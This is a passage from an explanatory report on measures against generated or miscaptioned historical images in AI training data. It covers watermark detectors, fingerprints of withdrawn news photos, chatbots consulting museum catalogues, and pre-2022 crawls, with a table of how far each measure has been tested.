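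Filtering by watermark is technically easier for the companies that own the detectors. Ali found that OpenAI's checker had no programming interface and that its website had strict limits, so checking 400 pictures took about four days. At that speed, checking the 5.85 billion image-text pairs in LAION-5B would take around 160,000 years. The AI Act now requires providers to make some means of detection available, but outside curators would need one that can handle pictures in bulk.

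Corrections and withdrawals may come after a dataset has been collected, and agencies send kill notices only to their customers. An update manifest can correct a record but not copies made earlier. Developers could find new alt text and missing pictures by downloading every page again before each training run, but they would still overlook corrections in the visible text unless they collected that text too.

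News agencies could also publish digital fingerprints of the pictures they withdraw, so that dataset builders could find copies at any web address, as investigators already do with known abuse images. The list would need a separate category for genuine photographs with false captions, because these should be recaptioned rather than deleted. It would also have to distinguish proven fakes from pictures that an agency removed only as a precaution, as ANP did with the whole SalamPix collection.

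Another approach is to leave the training data unchanged and let a chatbot consult an archive when it answers. Murray and Sternfeld describe servers that give chatbots access to data from the Rijksmuseum and the Smithsonian through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. If a curator corrects an entry, the chatbot can use the correction immediately, without further training. Outside developers built both servers from open data, apparently without the museums' formal endorsement. Murray and Sternfeld expect this method to give more accurate provenance information, but they report no measurements. The chatbot would also still repeat any error in the catalogue.

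| Measure | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes to archived videos | Tested on a small scale | ARCHANGEL's trial |
| Finding SynthID in OpenAI pictures | Tested on a small scale | Ali found it in 36 of 55 pictures posted after it first appeared |
| Requiring two detectors to agree | Tested on a small scale | 183 of 200 generated pictures caught, four of 200 genuine ones flagged |
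| Consulting museum records during a chat | Working software | No accuracy figures from Murray and Sternfeld |
| Signing digitised collections | In preparation | Northwestern had not tested signing by December 2025 |
| Filtering training data by credentials | Proposal | A question on the Library of Congress group's list |
| Sharing fingerprints of withdrawn news pictures | Proposal | A similar method exists for abuse images |

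The tested measures help people recognise or protect individual files. None of the tests trained a model on the resulting data, so they can't show whether such a model would make fewer mistakes about history.

### Crawls from before 2022

Developers who want to avoid generated pictures could use files saved before 2022, when the first widely used generators of realistic scenes reached the public. Such a file is very unlikely to show a scene invented with a text prompt. It may still be a conventional forgery, such as Adnan Hajj's picture of Beirut, or an old photograph that AI has sharpened or coloured, since tools for that were already popular.

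The date of a page isn't enough to date its picture, because the picture at an old address may have changed since. The advantage therefore depends on image files that someone saved at the time.

Old copies can also expose some false captions. If an archive saved the newspaper's page with the Velm photograph in 2016, the picture can't show a flood in June 2023. But the copy couldn't disprove a caption that placed the photograph in a 2009 flood, because it only shows that the picture existed by 2016. Old copies also wouldn't have helped with Grok's mistakes about Gaza, which assigned new pictures to older events.

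Old crawls also lack the corrections historians have made since. Matthäus's identification of the location as Berdychiv became widely known only in 2025, so a model trained entirely on pre-2022 pages would probably learn that the photograph shows Vinnitsa. Developers could recover some of these corrections by combining pre-2022 picture files with archives' current catalogue entries. They would have to match the two collections, and any errors or gaps in the catalogues would carry over into the captions.
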